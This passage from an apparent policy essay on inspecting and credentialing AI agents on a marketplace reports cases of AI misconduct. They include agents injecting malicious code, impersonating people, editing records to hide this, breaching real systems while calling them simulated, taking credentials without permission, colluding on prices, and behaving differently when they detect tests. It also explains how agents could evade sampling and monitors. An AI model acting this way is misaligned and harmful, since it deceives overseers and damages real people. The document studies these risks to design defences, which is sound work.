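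A platform with a list of its agents can do better still in this example by inspecting each agent once, starting with the most suspicious. It would find the thief after about 254 inspections. This requires that one inspection show whether an agent is a thief, but seeing an agent handle one refund honestly shows very little. If an inspection exposes the thief only with probability s, each agent's share of inspections should be proportional to the square root of p/s. So if two types of agent are equally suspect but thefts by one type are four times as hard to spot, that type should get twice as many inspections. Press also finds that as inspections become less reliable, the square-root rule performs closer to the best ordered search.

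Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, confirm the rule but criticise the looseness of Press's models. They state that the result requires exactly one offender, known and constant probabilities, and no false alarms. They also report that Meng and others object to minimising the average number of searches when there is time for only a fixed number. Meng and others say this makes little sense, and that the aim should be to minimise the chance that the offender gets through.

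The need for known probabilities is especially hard to meet. Scientific American's *Face Value* calls accurate estimates "a tall order" even for travellers, and platforms have far less experience with agents. But because inspections rise with the square root of the risk score, an agent whose score is four times too high gets only about twice as many inspections as it should.

In Press's model, offenders also can't choose their risk scores, but a thief who knows that the marketplace rarely inspects old accounts will try to get hold of one. The rule is therefore best understood as a reason to keep inspecting agents that look safe, not as the best response to an opponent that adapts.

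### When the record belongs to a different agent

A date importer's orchards and packing sheds change slowly, so last year's inspections reveal something about this year's dates. But an AI agent's operator can replace the agent's model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a new tool between one refund and the next, while the account name and record stay the same. Suppose an operator has a 1 in 20 chance of making a significant change each day, at random. Thirty days after the marketplace inspects the agent, the chance that no such change has happened is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

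A strategic agent can also build a good record so that it can exploit it later. Under the rule for dried dates, ten honest refunds earn the agent $3 and then give it a 90% chance of escaping inspection on its next action. If the marketplace also counts that record toward supplier payments, the agent can use that next action to divert $10,000. A hijacker can take over an account that already has a good record, and the longer that record is, the more valuable the account is to the hijacker.

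Australia's practice suggests that keeping separate records for different kinds of work would be a partial remedy. The scheme sets its requirements by product. According to the Freight & Trade Alliance, an Australian trade body, checks of an importer's documents will also no longer count towards its inspection record, so inspection rates will depend only on the results of inspections. The marketplace could likewise refuse to reduce inspection of large payments on the basis of a good record with small refunds, or to count a correctly completed registration form as evidence of honest work.

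### Keeping the savings without trusting the record too far

A platform can also set a minimum inspection rate for every agent, however good its record. The table shows how the strategic refund agent fares when the marketplace still requires ten passes but then inspects at different rates. It assumes that inspections never miss a theft and leaves out the small income from honest refunds.

| Minimum inspection rate | Undetected thefts as a share of all refunds | Penalty needed to deter a $30 theft |
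|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | $570 |
| 10% | 45% | $270 |
| 25% | 21% | $90 |
| 50% | 8% | $30 |

Honest agents that have qualified are also inspected at the minimum rate, so each step down the table gives up some of the savings from using records. For $30 refunds, the marketplace might accept a 10% rate backed by a deposit. For $10,000 payments, it would need either a much higher rate or a much larger deposit.

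Tying the record to one combination of model, instructions, tools and operator deals with changes made openly, because a new combination would start without a record. If the platform hosts the agent, it can check for changes itself. Otherwise it depends largely on the operator to report them, since tests like those of Fang and colleagues can reveal a substituted model but not new instructions.

Resetting the record after every change is safer but requires more inspections. With i = 10 and f = 0.1, an honest agent that changes after every 50 refunds would have 28% of them inspected, and one that changes after every 20 would have 55% inspected. Operators would have a reason to hide changes, or to delay security fixes that would reset their record. The marketplace could use the gentler Australian plan and inspect only four refunds after a minor update, which would reduce the 28% to about 17%.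 But one added line of instructions can make an honest agent steal, so a change that looks minor isn't necessarily safe.

A hijacked agent may show no change of version, and its operator can't report a takeover it hasn't noticed. Neither the record nor the reset rule would then prompt a closer look, so the agent would be inspected only at the minimum rate.

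## The case for credentials and limits on what agents may do

An agent with a spotless record can still be dangerous, because it may have been hijacked or a thief may have had it behave well long enough to build that record. Some advocates conclude that a platform should find out who sent the agent and what that person allowed, and then limit the damage that any agent can do, good or bad, instead of trying to infer the agent's aims.

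Loosemore calls this approach Know Your Agent and pairs checks on an agent's evidence with limits on its actions. The checks apply only to agents that supply evidence, so the limits have to protect the platform from the rest.

### One request, checked in order

Suppose a small seller on the marketplace lets its agent refund customers for broken goods, up to $50 each, until the end of the month. The agent asks to refund $40 for a cracked bowl.

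The marketplace starts by checking the operator's digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of a request, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. In the documentation for its Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa asks shops to rebuild the signed text from the request they received and check the signature against the agent's public key. The check fails if someone has altered a signed detail on the way.

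The marketplace then needs to know whether the seller permitted this exact action, and whether that permission has expired or the seller has cancelled it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft format for such permissions, includes an example in which a shopper authorises an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. The shopper's device signs these limits together with the agent's public key, so that nobody without the agent's secret key can use the permission. The permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Once the agent has chosen the goods, it signs the final purchase, and that signature expires after about five minutes.

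The marketplace doesn't have to act on a valid permission. It still applies its own limits, such as a spending cap and a list of allowed actions, and asks the person for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. The $40 refund would go through. If the agent asked to change the bank account that receives the seller's earnings, the marketplace would contact the seller directly, not through the agent, and wait for an answer, since a hijacked agent could approve its own request.

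In a similar example from Fortune (2026), a bank transfer or the release of medical records could trigger fresh confirmation. An agent that passes work to another agent can pass on only authority within the original limit.

If every check passes, the marketplace pays the refund and sends the seller a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason. In Fortune's example, the retailer's system records the agent, the task, the rule it applied, the time, the decision and the outcome. The user then reads in plain language that the agent searched three stores and that the retailer blocked its purchase because the user hadn't authorised buying. Receipts let people challenge what an agent did in their name. They also help the marketplace inspect agents with little effort, because a seller can spot a refund for a bowl it never sold.

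### Which schemes are in use

Payment networks have gone furthest with these measures. Visa and Mastercard have processed agents' transactions in production since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees an international system of identifiers for companies. VentureBeat reports that Visa must vet and approve an agent before it receives a signing key for Visa's protocol.

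Signed records of what the shopper wanted are newer. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced Verifiable Intent in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and promised to build it into the company's Agent Pay service in the coming months. The purchases of the previous December therefore came before the published specification, which was still at version 0.1 in April. Google has released a version of its similar Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that lets agents pay while the user is absent, on instructions the user has given in advance.

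Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. In April, the alliance announced that its working groups would use them as a starting point for common specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026), which its members are still developing. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is also still developing a way for shops, banks and networks to see what a consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). In September, PYMNTS reported that Visa and Mastercard were working with Ant International on a framework to make different Know Your Agent schemes work together (*Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026). In late November, Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) described Know Your Agent controls at Visa, BILL, Billtrust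 and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys as pilots.

Methods for proving which company is behind an agent are mostly still proposals. Griffin and colleagues propose Agent Mandate Credentials, which would cryptographically tie an agent to an identified organisation and to the powers that organisation had delegated. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) proposes attaching GLEIF's identifier to a protocol for agents, but it is one person's draft and no standards body has adopted it. The International Monetary Fund has urged regulators to require financial agents to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities, according to a note described in PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent*.

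Loosemore takes the payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together. But he doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing, where a permission is harder to express as an amount and a payee.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key sent a message and that nobody changed it. A signed permission also shows that a particular person allowed a certain kind of action. Neither is evidence of what the agent will do within that permission. A misaligned agent can have an honest operator, a secure key and a genuine permission. If an outsider hijacks an agent after it receives its key, its signatures remain valid. The marketplace therefore learns little about safety from checking signatures, except to the extent that having to give their names keeps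 dishonest operators away.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies compare each purchase with the limits the user signed, so the harm is bounded even if an attacker controls the agent.

That bound depends on which limits software can check. In Mastercard's format, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. A hijacked agent with the tennis permission could spend $299 at the permitted shop on a racket the shopper would not have chosen.

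The agent might also use the permission more than once. Three purchases of $290 each fall within a $300 limit, but they total $870. AP2's designers call this a double spend. Under their rules, the agent's non-deterministic part, whose output can vary between runs, must not sign a second, overlapping purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Developers must also prevent the agent's language model from tampering with those receipts. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A platform that wants a dependable limit on total spending needs someone outside the agent to keep the running total. This is harder when the permission covers several shops, because each shop sees only its own sale.

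Operators also have to be able to cancel permissions quickly. Griffin and colleagues expect agents to be short-lived and to work in groups on small tasks, so operators will need to issue and revoke credentials often, sometimes during a task. That may be difficult in systems where a third party has to vouch for every new credential. Short expiry times help when nobody notices a theft. A hijacker who takes over a 30-day permission on its first day can use it for a month. A 24-hour permission would reduce that to a day at most, but the seller would have to renew it every day.

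An agent that nobody has tampered with can also do the wrong thing without exceeding its permission. Liivak (2026), in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*, gives the example of an agent with a valid mandate and the right credentials that applies for a benefit its user isn't eligible for. The agency has to check eligibility itself, as it would for a human applicant.

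### Agents that arrive as ordinary users

Many agents will present no credentials. An agent can operate its user's own browser or phone, and the service may then receive the same cookies, account name and device signals as it would from the person. A valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a human is pressing the buttons. Loosemore points out that bot-detection software may sometimes infer that a program is clicking, but it can't reliably establish whether the account holder allowed it.

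Loosemore advises organisations to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents that are practically indistinguishable from customers. A rule like Amazon's, which requires agents to identify themselves, works only on operators that comply. If the marketplace set tighter limits for declared agents than for logged-in customers, operators would have a reason not to declare their agents. The marketplace would do better to apply the same limits to an action whoever appears to be taking it, and perhaps to offer declared agents a benefit such as faster access.

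The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and posed as several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

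Know Your Agent identity checks would have helped the project only if it had turned away everyone without a credential. Even then, a declared agent could have truthfully named a respected government institute as its operator. The project was protected because a maintainer had to approve code, whoever had submitted it. Loosemore recommends this kind of limit on consequential actions. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer with hundreds of submissions to read might have missed the problem.

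The incident also shows that an account name may reveal little about who is using the account. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off filters against misuse, so the incident is weak evidence of how often commercially available agents would behave this way. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

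### Certificates of good behaviour

An independent tester could issue another kind of credential, a signed statement that an agent has behaved well in tests. Unlike an operator's signature, this at least concerns the agent's behaviour. Visa's signing keys are already somewhat similar, since a key shows that Visa vetted and approved the agent at some point.

*Position* (Riemer et al., 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that agents should need a behavioural certificate before they make decisions that affect markets. The concern is tacit collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Customers can lose as much as they would to a cartel, but there is no agreement for a court to find.

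In one experiment, two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to produce. Full competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and perfect collusion to about $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average and earned 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90 on average but earned less, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, responded better to such instructions. When told that someone would monitor its behaviour, the small model earned 28% of the extra profit instead of 44%, although the margins of error overlap.

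Reading the agents' reasoning didn't expose the collusion either. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers could move the extra profit from about 1% of the maximum to 78%. Another copy of the model read the reasoning, but its estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models also failed to track the change. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's stated reasoning can establish intent, so regulators have to rely on what agents do in representative situations.

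Their certificate would depend on tests that stay off the public internet and change frequently. Testers would score an agent's prices and profits against varied opponents, including some known to collude and some known to compete. The certificate would cover one fixed template of instructions. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity would void it.

Riemer and colleagues leave the full design to others and acknowledge that an agent might recognise the certification test, price competitively while it lasts and collude afterwards. They suggest reading the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, and then steering it away from doing so. Third-party certification has an advantage here, because an operator might give a trusted tester access to a model's internals that it would refuse a marketplace.

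The rule about fixed instructions is harder to apply, because a marketplace that can't see an agent's instructions would keep accepting the certificate after a change had voided it. A hijacked agent would also keep its certificate until someone discovered the hijacking. An agent is easier to test properly for a narrow certificate, covering one product in one region, but that leaves most of its work uncovered, and a broad certificate covers more situations than anyone could test.

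Critics could also object that a simulated market with two sellers is too simple to justify a licensing system. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets may make collusion easier, because competitors and demand are often stable. They also argue against relying on monitoring agents and punishing violations afterwards, because tacit collusion leaves no violation to observe. This argument is convincing for prices but weaker for stolen refunds, because a seller can notice the missing money and complain. The case for certification is therefore strongest where victims can't tell that they have been harmed.

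### What limits cost, and what slips under them

Tight limits can remove much of the reason for using an agent. To illustrate a payment made in the user's absence, Google describes an agent that buys tickets from a limited run the moment they go on sale. The agent can't do this if it has to wait for the user to confirm. The marketplace has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a seller's agent makes 1,000 honest refunds a month, of which 900 are for more than $10, 200 for more than $50 and 50 for more than $200.

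| Refunds that need confirmation | Confirmations a month | Most that a hijacked agent can take in 1,000 refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10 | 900 | $10,000 |
| Above $50 | 200 | $50,000 |
| Above $200 | 50 | $200,000 |

With the $10 threshold, the seller confirms nearly every refund and might as well handle them without an agent. A person who receives 900 requests a month may also start approving them without reading them. A hijacked agent can still steal $10,000 in small amounts.

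A cap on total refunds would stop this, but it has to leave room for honest business. If honest refunds come to $45,000 in a normal month, the marketplace might set the cap at $60,000 to allow for busy periods, and a hijacked agent could then take up to that much. Dividing the cap into $2,000 a day limits the loss to $4,000 if the seller reads its receipts and reports the problem within two days. But it also stops the agent from issuing more than $2,000 in honest refunds on a day when a whole shipment arrives broken. The protection depends on both the cap and a prompt complaint, so it is weakest for sellers that never read their receipts.

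Caps on each agent also fail against an operator that runs many agents. Fifty agents with a daily allowance of $2,000 each can take $100,000 a day. KPMG warns that automation can break activity into thousands of small steps at all hours, which strains thresholds designed for human behaviour. The marketplace would have to total refunds by operator and by recipient as well as by agent, and an operator with enough false identities could still evade some of those checks.

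Some harms arise only from the total number of actions, even when each action is legitimate. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The objections came from people using AI rather than agents acting alone, and Loosemore accepts that Know Your Agent won't solve the whole problem. A signature and a permission would confirm that each resident wanted to object, which residents are entitled to do. A cap on objections would protect the municipality's staff but turn some of those residents away. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) likewise warn in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that measures against surges in demand can reduce fair access.

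Price limits have a similar gap. A seller's agent that charges $1.67 for something that costs $1 to make is within any reasonable limit, but when both agents in Riemer and colleagues' experiment charged that price, customers paid about 13% more than they would have under competition.

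## Can agents tell a check from real work?

If agents usually recognise checks, a clean record is weak evidence, as the sceptics argue. If they usually can't, realistic tests should both expose unsafe agents and restrain those that get in. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, language models distinguished tests from real use much better than chance, and newer models did so better than older ones, but they still made many mistakes. Some also misbehaved because they thought they were being tested, which neither side's simple models of screening allow for.

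### Sorting tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Each model's score, known as AUROC, was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse overall than a simple human baseline.

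Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

Small differences between these scores mean little because the scores depend on how researchers ask the questions. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 almost always said the requests had a practical motive, but usually said the same transcripts came from a benchmark.

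Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the risk to a platform, because a patient thief's agent only has to be nearly certain about a few real refunds. Suppose an agent rates how real each task looks, and its ratings for tests and real tasks follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If it steals only when a task looks so real that just one test in 10,000 would look as convincing, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, however well it can tell tests from real tasks. Being better at telling them apart lets it steal more afterwards.

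| AUROC | Thefts in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | About 30 |
| 0.83 | About 90 |
| 0.89 | About 240 |
| 0.95 | About 820 |

The bell curves are a guess that existing studies can't confirm. Li and colleagues asked each model at most five questions about each transcript, each with two possible answers, so their results are too coarse to show how often a model is almost certain. They consider their scores an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. That bound may not hold for an arriving agent, which can compare a staged refund with hundreds of real ones instead of judging a single transcript.

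### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can represent a situation as a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models of modest size. They could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activity, with a best AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But when they gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Models were hardly more likely to say they were being tested on the prompts that looked most test-like internally than on the others.

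Developers mostly report what models write in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning showed awareness of being tested significantly more often than that of its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting.

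These rates can make good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests and how little time Apollo had. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results would not be reliable. In 2025 Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios, saying it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

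None of this shows that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests. The best evidence for that comes from experiments that change whether or how models recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work in which reasoning about being tested reduced models' covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. Li and colleagues cite other researchers who altered the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed too. So recognising a test affects how at least some models behave, though the size of the effect on ordinary work is unknown.

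A model may also recognise a test but misjudge what the tester wants. OpenAI describes how a model could identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, which would lead it to fail.

A marketplace usually can't see an arriving agent's chain of thought. Even for developers, it is becoming less informative, since OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. If models write less often that they are being tested, that could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the models notice but don't write it down.

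### How far realism helps

Developers can make a test realistic by building it from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra complete that step again. Another model imitated the software tools' replies, so nothing Astra did affected real systems. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. It chose the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

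Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 41% to 51% in Apollo's tests. Realism probably explains much of the drop, but the two sets of tests also covered different work, and Apollo's were designed to tempt a model into deception. The rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%, so such remarks were still about 13 times as common in the replays as in real work, although the originals came from several models, some of which may remark on tests less often. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6%, and adds that models reasoned about grading or monitoring in general at almost the same rate in replays as in real use.

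That comparison could overstate how convincing the replays are, because the judge was the older model. It could also understate this, because the judge saw both versions side by side and an agent sees only one.

The replays still exposed misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of Astra's runs, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but Astra might have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

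A marketplace could replay old complaints in the same way, but it would have to be careful about which agents' conversations it used. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested judged transcripts written by Claude models to look more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with a different model did not remove the difference. If an agent takes over halfway through a complaint that another agent handled last year, the conversation may therefore look slightly artificial to it. Starting from the customer's first message would avoid this, but would test only the beginning of a long negotiation.

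### Models that took the real world for a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the tests and left the internet open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

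In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, it kept calling the internet a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

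Anthropic then changed what the model saw and replayed the moment before it committed to its plan. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload instead.

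The other three models reasoned differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly decided it was a sealed replica. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed the exercise covered it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model then treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise without ever calling them simulated.

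In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It is still unclear how far the models believed their own explanations. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak evidence of hidden doubts, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

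Training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But Anthropic found no single cause, and the behaviour has become less common in its newer models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In its reasoning in every harmful run, the model treated the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. Both were in fact simulated, so these runs are poor evidence of what the newer models would do to real people.

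### Uncertainty can make an agent reckless

In the simple models of testing, an agent that suspects a test behaves better, because it has admission to lose. Mythos 5 seems to have used the same suspicion as a reason to go further. A marketplace could meet both kinds of agent:

| Agent | Obvious test | Unclear whether it is a test | Plainly real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Behaves well | Weighs the risk of exposure | Misbehaves if it expects to get away with it |
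| Reckless | May misbehave, because nothing seems to be at stake | May misbehave, after deciding that it is a test | Often stops |

A crude test could catch reckless agents but miss strategic ones. Failing such a test also doesn't prove that an agent would harm real customers. AISI, which tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises for OpenAI's system card, raises the same concern. Astra attacked targets outside its task and often considered that they might be simulated. AISI says the results are notably weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in the real world if it attacks only when it correctly judges a target to be fake.

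Planting staged refunds among real ones risks leading some agents to treat the real ones as pretend, which the case for realistic tests leaves out. If the marketplace announces that one refund in 20 is staged, a strategic agent has a reason to handle all 20 honestly, but a reckless one could use the announcement as an excuse to treat them all as pretend, including the 19 that belong to real customers.

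The marketplace can reduce this risk without giving its tests away. It could attach a notice to every refund saying that the payment will move real money, which would also be true of staged refunds if the marketplace let them go through. It should also state what the agent may not do. In replays, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead about two-thirds of the time, and extra proof that the company was real barely changed that. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. AISI found that Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

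The notice works best right before the action. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the limits of its task, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A notice will not stop an agent that someone has instructed to steal.

An agent's explanation of its actions can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because references to a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If the marketplace asks agents to explain unusual refunds, it should have someone judge each refund before reading the explanation.

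### A model that failed its tests

Agents' ability to recognize tests hasn't made testing useless. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it deceived more than its predecessors and more readily went beyond its tasks.

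GPT-6.1 Astra didn't behave well enough to pass, whether or not it recognised the tests. This counts against the strongest sceptical view, that capable models will pass easily. It fits the more moderate view that the tests can catch deceptive or overeager models that aren't carefully hiding it, but that nobody can count the models that hid it successfully. Some of the failures might even have happened because a model recognised a test and thought nothing was at stake, though the published accounts don't discuss this.

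By contrast, Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the incidents later revealed. This was partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. After the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

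Both companies also had far better access to their models than a marketplace would have to an agent. They could read the models' reasoning, run thousands of copies and replay a single decision with one fact changed. Most of their tests involved programming, cybersecurity or research. None of the studies measured whether an agent run by a stranger can tell a staged customer from a real one. Even if the agent couldn't, its operator might.

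### An experiment on the marketplace itself

The marketplace could find out by comparing how the same agents handle staged and real refunds. It would recruit operators who agree that, for a few months, some of their customers may be staged. It would also add its own agents, built on several current models, and instruct some of them to steal whenever they judged it safe. Without those agents, finding no difference in behavior might mean only that no agent was inclined to steal.

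A computer would send each agent staged requests at random times, matched to real requests by value, type of goods and time of day. Inspectors would examine every refund and ask real customers what had happened. They would not be told which requests were staged until they had recorded a verdict. The marketplace would repay any customer who lost money.

If agents broke the rules equally often on staged and real requests, the staged ones would be a fair guide to real work. A lower rate on staged requests would point to strategic evasion, and a higher rate to recklessness. To separate the effect of suspicion from other differences, the marketplace could also pick a random half of each kind and warn agents that the request might be a test, which would be true of every request. If the warning made agents behave worse, the marketplace would know not to use it.

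Suppose agents steal in 1% of real refunds and 0.5% of staged ones. The marketplace would need about 4,700 refunds of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It would need more if a few agents handled most of the refunds, because decisions by the same agent resemble each other. The marketplace should therefore spread the requests over many operators and models.

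An agent waiting to steal a $10,000 payment would handle small refunds honestly, so the experiment should include some large staged payments and compare them with real ones. Even then, an agent that steals once a year could escape notice. The marketplace would also have to repeat the experiment as new models arrived, since the newest models have so far been the best at recognising tests.

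## How many actions must be inspected?

Random inspection examines real work that agents have already done, so it doesn't depend on disguising a test. Few platforms have the resources to examine every action, so they must decide how many to sample. The standard method in nuclear inspection is to fix the smallest loss that matters, work out how many items would have to be falsified to hide it, and choose a sample large enough to include at least one of those items with the required probability.

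### From an amount to a sample

IAEA (2022), the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls the smallest loss that matters a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The glossary also gives 20%, 50% and 90% as common targets for the chance of detecting a diversion of that size.

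*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, works through the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. To obtain 75 kg, a thief would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. To have at least a 50% chance of detecting this, the inspector counts all the assemblies, picks five at random and measures whether they contain nuclear material. The plant fails the inspection if any of the five is a dummy.

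The marketplace can do the same with money. Suppose it wants to detect any agent that steals $300 in a month, and that an agent makes 200 refunds of $30 each. The agent would need ten false refunds to steal that much.

Let N be the number of refunds, D the number of false ones, n the number the marketplace inspects at random, and β the chance it will accept of missing every false one. Any particular false refund has a chance of 1 − n/N of falling outside the sample. The chance that all D fall outside is therefore about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

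n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up to a whole number. With 200 refunds, ten false ones and a 5% chance of missing them all, n is 52. If a single violation matters, perhaps because each action is a $10,000 payment, n is 190.

| Violations among 200 actions | Inspections for a 50% chance of finding at least one | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 190 |
| 2 | 59 | 137 | 156 |
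| 5 | 26 | 74 | 91 |
| 10 | 14 | 42 | 52 |
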